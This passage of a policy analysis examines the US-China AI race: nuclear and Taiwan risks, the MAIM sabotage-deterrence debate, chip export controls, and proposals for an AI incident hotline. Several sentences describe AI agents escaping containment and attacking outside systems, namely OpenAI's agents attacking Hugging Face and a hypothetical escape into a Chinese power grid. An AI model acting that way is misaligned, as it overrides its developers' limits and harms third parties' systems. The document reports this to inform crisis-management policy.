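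But these countermeasures can be dangerous too. Fearon mentions missiles that would need no further instructions after launch, which would make them harder to disrupt but also impossible to recall. Russia has developed Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences. AI could therefore start a new nuclear arms race even without making a disarming attack possible. Fearon expects few leaders to plan such an attack in cold blood. He worries more about an intense crisis in which each side fears the other is about to strike.

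### Taiwan

Taiwan is where several of these dangers are most likely to combine, because China claims the island and American AI developers depend on TSMC's factories there. Beijing's claim is much older than the AI industry, so AI would probably be only one of the reasons for a war.

Beijing can see American help for Taiwan's defence as preparation for permanent separation, while Taipei can see Chinese military exercises as preparation for an invasion. The commitment problem could make this worse, because Chinese leaders would have a reason to act early if they thought that AI would soon let the United States defend the island against any attack. A war that stopped TSMC's production would also hurt American AI developers more than Chinese ones, which already have trouble getting the best processors. But Chinese industry buys many other chips from Taiwan, and an invading force could not count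 on capturing the factories in working order.

American dependence on Taiwan's chips will fall as TSMC expands in Arizona. A war would then do less economic damage, but Beijing might also conclude that Washington had less reason to fight.

Better AI could help either side in a war over Taiwan. Fearon expects that more accurate targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific early in an attack. Their bases there are already vulnerable to missiles. The same technology could help Taiwan hit ships and troops crossing the strait. Fearon compares war between conventional powers to wrestling, where strength and skill decide the outcome, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, where the side that cares more may accept more risk. Leaders in Beijing and Washington could each believe that the other cares less about Taiwan.

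The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American research institute, tested how such a war might develop in an exercise called Azure Dragon. It concluded that limited nuclear war could grow out of intense conventional fighting over Taiwan. It also found that using nuclear weapons in the region would not automatically lead to an all-out exchange, but that the margin for avoiding one was narrow and fragile. The institute then ran simulations with a language model, which agreed with these findings but provide little independent support because the model was trained on data from the exercise.

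Mueller notes that in a war over Taiwan, either the United States or China might attack the other's AI sector to weaken it or force concessions, even if AI had nothing to do with how the war started.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed using the threat of sabotage as a deterrent. In *Superintelligence Strategy* they argued that any great power would threaten to sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate the world with AI, and that if both sides knew this, neither would make such an attempt. They called the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

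*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) explains that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) works through pre-emption. A state disables a dangerous project before it succeeds, so the threat can deter even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage. Mutual assured destruction, which the name recalls, relies on retaliation, since each side can destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack.

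The arrangement makes three demands of each state:

- It must be able to see a dangerous project early enough to respond.
- It must have the means to stop the project, and its rival must believe that it would use them. Supporters envisage a ladder of responses that starts with covert interference and ends with physical attacks, so that the rival has chances to back down.
- It must be able to survive the rival's response, and it must keep its ability to sabotage as the rival improves its defences.

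States have sabotaged other countries' weapons programmes before. Barnett and Scher cite Allied operations against Nazi Germany's atomic project, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, and American cyber operations against North Korea's. The operations against North Korea did not stop it from building a nuclear arsenal. An attack on American or Chinese data centres would be far riskier than the attacks on Germany and Iran, which had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

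The threat also has to be very reliable if the prize is large. Suppose a state has to put 20 points into a project that is worth 100 if it succeeds. The threat will deter it only if it expects sabotage to stop the project more than 80% of the time. If success would bring world domination worth 1,000 points, the threshold rises to 98%.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise a similar objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. A state loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a determined state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow the project down. They add that its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions, and that it might choose safer methods to avoid provoking an attack. Their answer shows how threats could slow a race, but not that they would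 stop a government that thought victory was worth almost any sacrifice.

### Would anyone know when to act?

Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that MAIM lacks the clear red line that helps nuclear deterrence work. Governments know when a nuclear attack has happened, but AI improves gradually. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the red line at fully autonomous AI research, in which a huge fleet of AI systems designs its successors without people.

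In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis objects that a state could approach this point in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack. He compares this with Taiwan, where American policy is deliberately ambiguous but the implicit red line is the start of an invasion. An invasion fleet is hard to miss, but rivals could fail to notice until very late that a company is handing a little more of its research to AI each month.

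Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a deterrent can be vague. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack might bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the power grid. This shows that the threshold can be uncertain, but a blackout is public, while a state watching a foreign laboratory might have to act on a spy's account of an experiment.

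*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, by Jason Ross Arnold in AI Frontiers, focuses on this difficulty. Supporters of deterrence hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, since a state cannot make a precise threat against activity it cannot see, and without such a threat it may not get the inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information raises the risk of war, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence. They expect states to begin with ordinary espionage and add inspections later. This could break the circle, but states would have to depend on espionage during the first and most dangerous years.

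The same critics doubt that sabotage could stop a project spread across many sites. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by Michael Mazarr of RAND, argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Abecassis adds that developers can restart from an earlier copy of their work. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm used against Iran, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have affected. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the largest AI projects still depend on a fragile supply of chips and on huge data centres that are hard to hide or protect. This reply is reasonable for now, but it becomes weaker if developers learn to do the same work with less compute or in more places.

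### Too fast to stop, or too dangerous to try

Abecassis thinks that self-improving AI might advance too quickly for a rival to notice and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections it takes months to years to reach superintelligence. But even if it takes months, a rival may have little time to respond near the end. *Agreements Have a Clock* models the AI Futures Project's 18-month scenario, and in that model AI makes half of its progress in about the last three months. A government that waited for clear evidence could have only weeks to choose between doing nothing and attacking a nuclear power.

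War games provide a little evidence about how governments might behave. In two AI exercises that Abecassis describes, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other in secret. This slowed both sides' progress, but he had not seen espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes stop it in any game. He acknowledges that his sample is small, but it suggests that sabotage could become a regular part of the race rather than a threat that prevents the race.

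Escalation would be more likely if states protected their AI projects well. *Against racing to AGI* is sympathetic to deterrence because it slows both sides, but warns that if covert sabotage and cyberattacks stopped working, only the threat of missiles would remain. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want states to avoid protecting their projects in ways that look like a bid for dominance. This conflicts with the need to protect models from thieves and spies, since many of the same measures keep saboteurs out.

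RAND's researchers mostly prefer resilience to threats of sabotage. Mazarr favours it alongside restraint and assurances, and the strategy of Frelinger and Mueller also relies on making the American AI industry harder to disrupt. Mueller groups the ways of averting an attack into three: protect the targets, threaten to retaliate, or offer the rival something better than war. Protection can help because a rival is less likely to attack if it expects to fail. But if protection convinces the rival that it will soon be unable to stop a decisive project, it may attack while it still can.

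Abecassis would keep deterrence but move the red line much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in large data centres. Outsiders can detect these more easily and would have more time to respond. Both countries would have to give up some useful AI that neither considers dangerous. They are unlikely to accept that under threat alone, so his proposal resembles a treaty, in which the parties could also try to make progress reversible.

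## Export controls and the attempt to stay ahead

The United States limits China's supply of advanced chips through export controls, which are legal restrictions on selling chips, chip-making equipment or AI services to foreign buyers. Some people who worry about an AI race see these controls as a way to avoid its worst outcomes. If America were far enough ahead, they argue, it could slow down when its systems became dangerous without being overtaken, and it would have something to offer China in negotiations.

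IFP recommends extending the American lead in AI through tighter controls on chips and the machines that make them, better protection against theft and distillation, and more electricity for data centres. It also wants Washington and Beijing to write joint guidelines for managing rapid AI progress, so Washington would be asking China to cooperate while trying to hold it back.

The 2013 race model gives some support to the strategy of staying ahead, because in the model a leader that can see it is far ahead takes every precaution. But the strategy can only work if export controls slow China down more than they provoke it, and if America uses the extra time for safety.

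### From machines to chips

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes the controls. A company that wants to sell a controlled product abroad must apply to the bureau for a licence. Under a "presumption of denial" the bureau normally refuses, while under "case-by-case review" it considers each sale on its merits. The rules also cover many products that foreign companies make with American technology, so Washington can bar TSMC from making an advanced processor for a Chinese customer.

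On 7 October 2022 the bureau restricted several stages of the supply chain at once. Converge Digest's *Summary of new U.S. multilateral controls on advanced semiconductors* (2022) lists advanced chips, computers containing them, chip-making machines, and the parts China would need to build such machines itself. Americans also needed a licence to help advanced Chinese chip factories. The limits on chips affected Chinese AI developers first, while those on machines were meant to keep Chinese factories from making replacements.

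The first rules measured a chip partly by how fast it could exchange data with other chips, so Nvidia sold versions with slower connections to China. In October 2023 the bureau replaced that test with one based on performance density, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains. The bureau also required licences for exports to 43 countries, to stop Chinese buyers from ordering through them.

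The tests are based on total processing performance (TPP), roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip can do per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Sweeping New Rule Restricting Exports Of AI Chips* (2025), the limits cover any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and any with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. Without the density test, a buyer could get around the first limit by combining many small, efficient chips.

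In December 2024 the bureau extended its export controls to high-bandwidth memory and more chip-making equipment (Covington, *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing*, 2024). In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export advanced chips to almost every country, with exceptions for 18 allies. Nvidia called the rule "unprecedented and misguided" (Semafor, *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence*, 2025), and the Trump administration never enforced it.

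### The H20 and the H200

After the 2023 rules, Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20. Its TPP is only about 2,400, but its fast memory makes it good at running finished models. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for it, which stopped sales. The administration reversed this in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from the chip in China. That December Trump said he would also allow sales of the much more powerful H200 to China, for a 25% share.

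The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the H200 decision into effect on 15 January. Chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The exporter must show that its sales will not delay chips for American customers, and an independent American laboratory must test each shipment. A company's exports of a chip to China may not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States.

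A limit like this keeps America ahead but could still let China's computing power grow quickly. But Chinese companies have ordered few H200s, so China's policy has probably restricted sales more than the American limit has.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can also use American chips without importing them, by renting time on them in a foreign data centre. Chris Miller, in *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem*, cites reports that Tencent signed a $1.2 billion contract with a data centre in Japan, and that ByteDance and Alibaba trained models overseas. The Bureau of Industry and Security used to say that the controls did not cover such services, because the provider shipped nothing to the customer.

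That changed with a rule the bureau released on 16 November 2026, which took effect three days later. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes two main requirements:

- Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States needs a licence if they know it will give a company based in China, or in another country under an American arms embargo, access to more than 12 million TPP. A subsidiary of such a company counts too.
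- Anyone sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil needs a licence, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in the United States. Suppliers that use this exemption must report their shipments every month.

Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies.

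WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the exemption for American firms does not apply to the data-centre requirement. Microsoft could therefore receive chips in Malaysia without a licence, but would need one to rent large numbers of them to Alibaba.

Twelve million TPP equals the computing power of about 750 H100s, far fewer than the tens of thousands of chips that developers use to train frontier models. The limit applies to each data centre, or to a group of data centres that share work. A Chinese company could apparently still rent a few hundred chips at each of several unconnected sites and use them to answer customers' questions, but it could not combine them for a large training run. The rule also exempts systems that only recommend products or content, so ByteDance could still rent chips to choose which videos TikTok shows.

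Foreign data centres that already serve these customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. WilmerHale doubts that the bureau has the legal authority for all of this. The bureau had supported a bill that would have given it power over remote access, but Congress has not passed it.

### Nvidia and the cabinet

Nvidia has a financial interest in looser controls. It made about $17 billion, or 13% of its revenue, in China in the financial year that ended in January 2025. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied Trump to allow more sales and said there was no evidence of smuggling. Nvidia also makes the strategic argument that China will build a complete replacement for American technology if it cannot buy the original, which could be true even though it suits the company to say so.

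Bessent and Lutnick's disagreement over chips became public in November. Bessent said that his department, State, Defense and the trade representative had wanted for months to restrict sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that ran data centres in Malaysia, but that the decision belonged to Lutnick's Commerce Department. Megaspeed has reportedly bought more than $4 billion worth of Nvidia chips, according to the Associated Press' *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). The Justice Department is investigating whether Megaspeed broke export law, and the company denies that it did.

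Huang resigned on 12 November after reports that he had had an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom American intelligence suspects of spying. China denies the allegation. Trump made light of it and helped Huang get his job back on 23 November.

Commerce announced the new rule during this affair and said it was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Lutnick has agreed to testify to the Senate on 10 December, according to Financial Express' *Why is US Treasury secy Bessent criticising Commerce chief Lutnick*.

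The president's own policy is unclear. Bessent claims that Trump wanted China to receive no Nvidia chips "above H100s" (Catalini and Rugaber, 2026, *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*). But the January rule allows the H200, which has the same processing power as the H100 and faster, larger memory. After these reversals, Chinese planners would be unwise to rely on American chips, even when they are for sale.

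### How far behind is China?

By one estimate, America has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, five times China's 15%. But estimates like this depend on whether they count chips by location, owner or user. Miller cites estimates that rented foreign chips supply a fifth of the computing power Chinese technology companies use. If the 15% counts only chips inside China, and those companies use all of them, they use about 19% of the world's capacity (15/0.8).

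Miller writes that the rented share of Chinese companies' computing power could have reached a third in 2027. If their computing power would otherwise double every year, losing a fifth of it would set them back about four months, and losing a third about seven. These estimates assume that the new rule works perfectly and that the companies find no other chips.

Estimates of Chinese chip production also differ. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Three months later Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading 910C chips in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output, which implies about 300,000 for 2025. Some of the difference may come from what was counted, since each 910C contains two processors and Huawei had a stock of processors that TSMC had made for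 it through an intermediary. Kessler also had a reason to give a low number, since it made his controls look effective. Both figures were forecasts, and neither covers China's other chipmakers.

China is closer to the United States in AI models than in chips. In January 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Trump's figure of a year is within that range. Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2025 found a much smaller gap using scores from a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. The best American model's score was 9.3% higher than the best Chinese model's in January 2024, but only 1.7% higher in February 2025.

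These measures disagree partly because they test different things. Voters mostly ask everyday questions, which many models answer well, while Epoch's index includes difficult mathematics and programming. All the comparisons leave out models that companies have not released. If American companies hold back their best systems for longer than Chinese companies do, the true gap is larger than these comparisons show.

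### Smuggling and copying

Smuggling makes it harder to tell how well the controls work. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because researchers rely on scattered evidence such as court cases, resellers' advertisements and unusual trade flows. Adding Megaspeed's purchases to the total would be a mistake, because if its chips stayed in Malaysia, they were rented, which was legal at the time.

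Distillation lets a developer get some of the benefit of a rival's computing power without any of its chips. Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. This is evidence of a large effort to copy Claude, although it comes from a company that competes with all three and supports stricter controls. Neither Anthropic's statement nor White House officials' accusations after the release of Kimi K3 show how much distillation improved the Chinese models.

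Distillation also complicates the argument for staying ahead. If Chinese companies depend on it heavily, faster American progress gives them better models to copy, and an American pause would slow them somewhat too. America would then lose less of its lead than the gap in months suggests. If they hardly depend on it, they would keep advancing during the pause.

### China's answer

China has responded to the chip controls by spending heavily on its own industry and restricting exports of minerals that America needs. In December 2024, just after the Biden administration tightened the controls, Beijing banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips, satellites and weapons. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) reports that China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, about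 80% of its natural graphite and 36% of its mined antimony.

China added export controls on seven rare earth elements in April 2025 and widened them that October. The April controls followed Trump's tariffs, so chips were only part of the dispute. But the controls showed that China could quickly hurt American industry, and The Straits Times reports that they helped make Washington back down.

Trump and Xi reached a truce in South Korea at the end of October 2025, and China suspended its ban on exporting critical minerals for a year. This November it extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). China still applies its ordinary licensing rules and bans exports to American military users. Its Commerce Ministry says that the new data-centre rule broke understandings between the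 two presidents, and has threatened countermeasures.

Retaliation would hurt China too. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, argues in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* that Beijing should hold off on new rare earth controls because they would destroy the truce. She expects Beijing to work with the friendlier members of Trump's team. That may get harder in January, when the Democrats take over Congress and are likely to press for stricter chip controls.

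The controls also signal American intentions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) describes their purpose as restricting technology that China could use to modernise its military. The January 2026 rule refers to maintaining America's "technological superiority". Neither gives Beijing an assurance that America will use its lead to be careful. Someone in Beijing who expects that superiority to become permanent has the motive for sabotage or early attack described in the previous section.

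### Can Washington trade chips for restraint?

America has already relaxed export controls in exchange for concessions. When it allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, Lutnick said the decision was part of a deal over rare-earth magnets. After the truce reached in South Korea, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended for a year a rule extending its restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted companies. China suspended its newest rare-earth controls at about the same time.

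These trades show that Beijing values relief from the controls. But Washington used the controls to get minerals, and no published agreement trades a chip control for a limit on AI development. Each time America gives up a control in a trade dispute, it has less to offer in negotiations over AI safety.

A more basic problem with offering chips in return for restraint is that China could keep the chips and use them to race later. Without that risk, the offer could change China's choice in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier. China gets 3 points from mutual restraint and 4 from racing while America holds back, so a reward of chips worth 2 points would make restraint worth 5, and China would prefer it. America could reduce the risk by renting out computing power instead of selling chips, since it could switch off access if China broke the deal. Miller notes that some analysts defended the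 old rental loophole on similar grounds, since a China that depended on foreign data centres would give Washington leverage. The November rule gives up some of that leverage to slow China now, although the bureau could still grant licences as part of a deal.

### Has a leader ever slowed down?

A lead buys less time than one might expect. If the leader is *L* months ahead and slows to a fraction *g* of its rival's speed, the rival catches up after *L*/(1 − *g*) months. For the smallest, average and largest gaps in Epoch's estimate, this gives:

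| Lead | Leader stops | Leader goes at half speed | Leader goes at three-quarters speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 8 months | 16 months |
| 7 months | 7 months | 14 months | 28 months |
| 14 months | 14 months | 28 months | 56 months |

In Gan's main example, the pace that was best for all the labs together took 51 months longer than racing. A seven-month lead would cover only a small part of that, though it might be enough to repair a particular fault or test one dangerous model properly. But a rival that stole the model could wipe out the lead overnight, and the leader couldn't spend its whole lead on such work if it wanted to stay in front.

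Companies have sometimes used a lead to work on safety. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent about six months making it safer before releasing it in March 2023, when no competitor had a model as good. But in the meantime it released ChatGPT, which pushed Google and others to hurry. OpenAI and Anthropic paused training in 2026 because of accidents, so those pauses are weak evidence of what a company does with a lead.

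The American government has not used its lead to slow frontier development. Even while it kept Anthropic's models off the market, work on their successors could continue. The atomic bomb is not an encouraging precedent either. From 1945 to 1949, the United States was the only country that had it. The United States proposed international control but kept making bombs while the talks failed.

This record does not prove that a future president would waste a lead. A president who saw clear evidence of danger might be more willing to stop if China were a year behind than if it were a month behind. But the US government has not yet said how large a lead would be enough, or what it would do with one.

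## Talks and incident channels between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have talked about AI on and off since 2024 without first agreeing to slow it down. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Neither has accepted any limit on AI development in these talks.

### What talks can do without a treaty

Talks can reduce the risk that one side mistakes an accident for an attack. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns that governments may increasingly see system failures as hostile acts. As AI systems become more autonomous and opaque, it gets harder to tell a malfunction from deliberate escalation.

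Talks can also produce shared definitions. The Center for American Progress cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who has found that "loss of control" has many meanings in China. Before the September talks, Chinese state television called for distinguishing genuine security threats from technological competition. The Center wants the two governments to start with a narrow definition of a security threat and expand it later. Without a shared definition, China could dismiss an American warning as an attempt to hold back Chinese companies.

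Small agreements let each side see whether the other keeps its word. Suppose America thinks there is a 40% chance that China would hold back if America did, and will hold back only if that chance is at least 50%. It expects a China that would hold back to keep a minor promise 95% of the time, and a China that would race to keep it 60% of the time. If China keeps the promise, America's estimate rises to 0.38/(0.38 + 0.36), or about 51%, enough for it to hold back. If China breaks it, the estimate falls to about 8%. When a promise is easy to keep, breaking it is much stronger evidence than keeping it.

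The two countries tried something similar in September 2015, when Barack Obama and Xi Jinping set up a hotline on cybercrime and agreed that their governments would not hack companies to steal commercial secrets. Chinese break-ins at American companies became less common for a while, though the decline had started before the agreement. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it.

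### From Geneva to Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained that China was misusing AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement. Xiao and colleagues write that the meeting made AI a standing item in talks between the governments, but this overstates the result, since Biden left office without a second round.

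In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting, so each can hold the other to it. But the agreement covers only the final decision. AI could still help detect incoming missiles or recommend targets, and a president with ten minutes to respond to an AI warning may have little real control.

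Sun Chenghao, one of the Tsinghua authors, thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic. He suggests the two countries go through these systems step by step to find where AI would be most dangerous, and agree on red lines there. He also wants Britain, France and Russia to adopt the 2024 principle, and suggests extending it to other strategic weapons.

When Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, he and Xi agreed to resume government talks on AI. One contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a Stanford University expert forum, counted the start of "institution-building efforts to address mutual vulnerabilities" among the summit's less noticed achievements. The governments next met on the subject four months later. Bessent led the American side, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related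 issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive. According to the Center for American Progress, Washington had suggested asking AI companies in both countries to police themselves and share information to prevent cyberattacks.

### Two versions of the September agreement

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House published the results late on the last evening and the Chinese government published its own version the next day. The article *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which match closely except for a few words:

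| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed to establish it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
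| Incident channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

The White House also claimed that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (SI). Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry replied only that it "respects the US side's wording". The difference does no harm as long as SI means AI in general. But if an American official later took "SI incident" to mean only an incident involving superintelligence in the strict sense, officials would have nothing to report through the channel, because nobody has built a superintelligent system.

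Neither text defines an incident or limits what anyone may build. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The analysts it cites saw no major breakthrough but valued the new working groups, which could keep disputes from escalating.

### What happened in Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the new dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgement in command. He said the talks should prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems".

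Trump and Xi met on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as first saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and then, in the same interview, that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". The first wording would rule out many autonomous weapons, because a drone that picks its own target makes a military decision. Few commanders would call one drone strike a major military action, so the second wording would rule out hardly any.

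The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention military decisions. It records an agreement to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, but presents Xi's request to keep AI under human control only as his own view. The Chinese side may have considered the military understanding too vague or too sensitive to publish, or Bessent may have made a general remark by Xi sound like a commitment. Nobody outside the two governments can tell which, because, as VOA reports, no written statement mentions the understanding.

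A written version would also need to define human involvement, because an officer could be involved and still approve whatever the computer suggests. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that unless governments define which decisions people must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machines' recommendations. Liao added that nobody has yet worked out enough concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war.

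The incident channel was also unfinished. On the day of the summit, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported that the governments would settle the channel's details in the coming days, but they had not published any by early December. It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place separately from the summit.

Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December, which would be an obvious occasion to publish terms for the channel or the "joint guardrails" that Trump has promised. But trade may take up most of their time, because they still have to settle the future of their tariff truce. The Standard's *Pyongyang's Beijing pivot* (2026) reports that Washington proposed new duties of up to 20% on Chinese goods in late November.

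### How an incident channel would work

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. These questions would arise if, for example, AI agents escaped from a test at an American company and broke into the network that runs a Chinese city's electricity.

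The two governments would first need to agree on which incidents to report. They could agree to report any AI system that enters the other country's government, military or infrastructure networks without permission, even if it does no damage. A broader rule might fill the channel with reports of ordinary hacking. If the rule required serious damage, the call might not come until after a blackout, when Chinese officials would already be looking for someone to blame.

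Someone in Washington then has to know about the escape. OpenAI took about a week to work out that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, so each government would need to require its companies to report such incidents quickly. The call should go to officials who are on duty around the clock with technical staff beside them. China's internet regulator, foreign ministry and army could each claim the job of taking it. If the regulator answered while the army was planning a response, the warning might reach the army too late.

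The American officials would say when the agents escaped, which systems they had entered, how to recognise their traffic, and when the company expected to stop them. They would not need to reveal how the model works. They would find it harder to decide whether to explain how the agents got in, because American power stations might have the same flaw.

China would also have to consider that the call might be a lie, since a government could attack on purpose and claim it was an accident. Suppose that of 200 break-ins, 100 are accidents and 100 are attacks, and that the responsible government calls after 90 of the accidents and 60 of the attacks. Then 90 of the 150 calls, or 60%, are truthful. If callers had to give details that an attacker would not want to reveal, and switch off the agents at an announced time, governments might call after only 10 of the attacks. If they still called after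 90 of the accidents, 90% of calls would be truthful.

But in that case 90 of the 100 break-ins without a call would be attacks. Once both sides rely on a channel, silence looks much more like a sign of an attack, even if a company was just slow to notice its own accident.

### What the cold war hotlines did

American journalists often compare the new channel to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. That link, which the two governments agreed on in June 1963, was a teleprinter line. During the Cuban missile crisis the previous October, the Americans had needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. Written messages gave leaders time to think and translators time to get the words right. Operators tested the line every hour, so each side knew that the other was there.

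The hotline between Washington and Moscow proved useful in the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson told Moscow that the American aircraft heading towards it were only going to help. Soviet commanders could otherwise have thought the aircraft were attacking Moscow's Arab allies. Johnson could give this assurance because he knew what his pilots were doing. An AI channel would have much the same purpose, but a government may not know what a company's escaped AI agents will do next.

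The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 dealt with more routine dangers. American and Soviet ships had been shadowing each other so closely that they sometimes collided. The two navies agreed not to simulate attacks on each other's ships, to use agreed signals when manoeuvring nearby, and to warn of exercises that could endanger others. Naval attachés exchanged information about incidents, and officers met every year to review them. The agreement did not limit the size of either navy. Dangerous encounters became less common, but in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea.

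An AI version might forbid tests that let agents reach the other country's infrastructure, and have engineers from both sides review each year's accidents. The Center for American Progress suggests starting with an American technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack, with time for Chinese questions. A regular review would give both sides practice in talking before an emergency. But responsibility would be harder to establish than at sea, where a captain can see that a foreign ship has come too close, and engineers may argue for weeks about who was responsible for a program.

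### When nobody answers

Chinese officials have often left American crisis calls unanswered. After a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane in April 2001, the American ambassador could not reach anyone with authority for hours. In August 2022 China cancelled several military talks, including regular meetings on safety at sea, in protest at a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives. The safety meetings did not resume until 2024. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart, and Beijing said the Americans had not created the right atmosphere.

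The telephones worked, but Chinese officers need political approval before they discuss a crisis, and their leaders may want to agree on a position first. Beijing also grants or withholds contact to reward or punish American behaviour. Some Chinese strategists compare crisis lines to seat belts for a reckless driver, because they think the lines make American forces more willing to operate close to China.

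The governments could prepare for this by agreeing that a duty officer may accept a warning without discussing it. If nobody confirmed the warning within, say, half an hour, the caller would send the same message through the embassy and the agencies that respond to cyberattacks. Frequent test messages would show early if one side had stopped answering. The governments could also agree never to suspend the channel as a protest, though China could break that promise when the channel was most needed.

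### Scientists and former officials

Unofficial talks, often called Track 2 dialogues, bring together scholars, scientists and retired officers who can discuss ideas without committing their governments. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution in Washington have held 14 rounds of these talks on AI and international security since October 2019. They have published three reports on AI terminology, which can help officials see where an English term and its Chinese translation differ in meaning.

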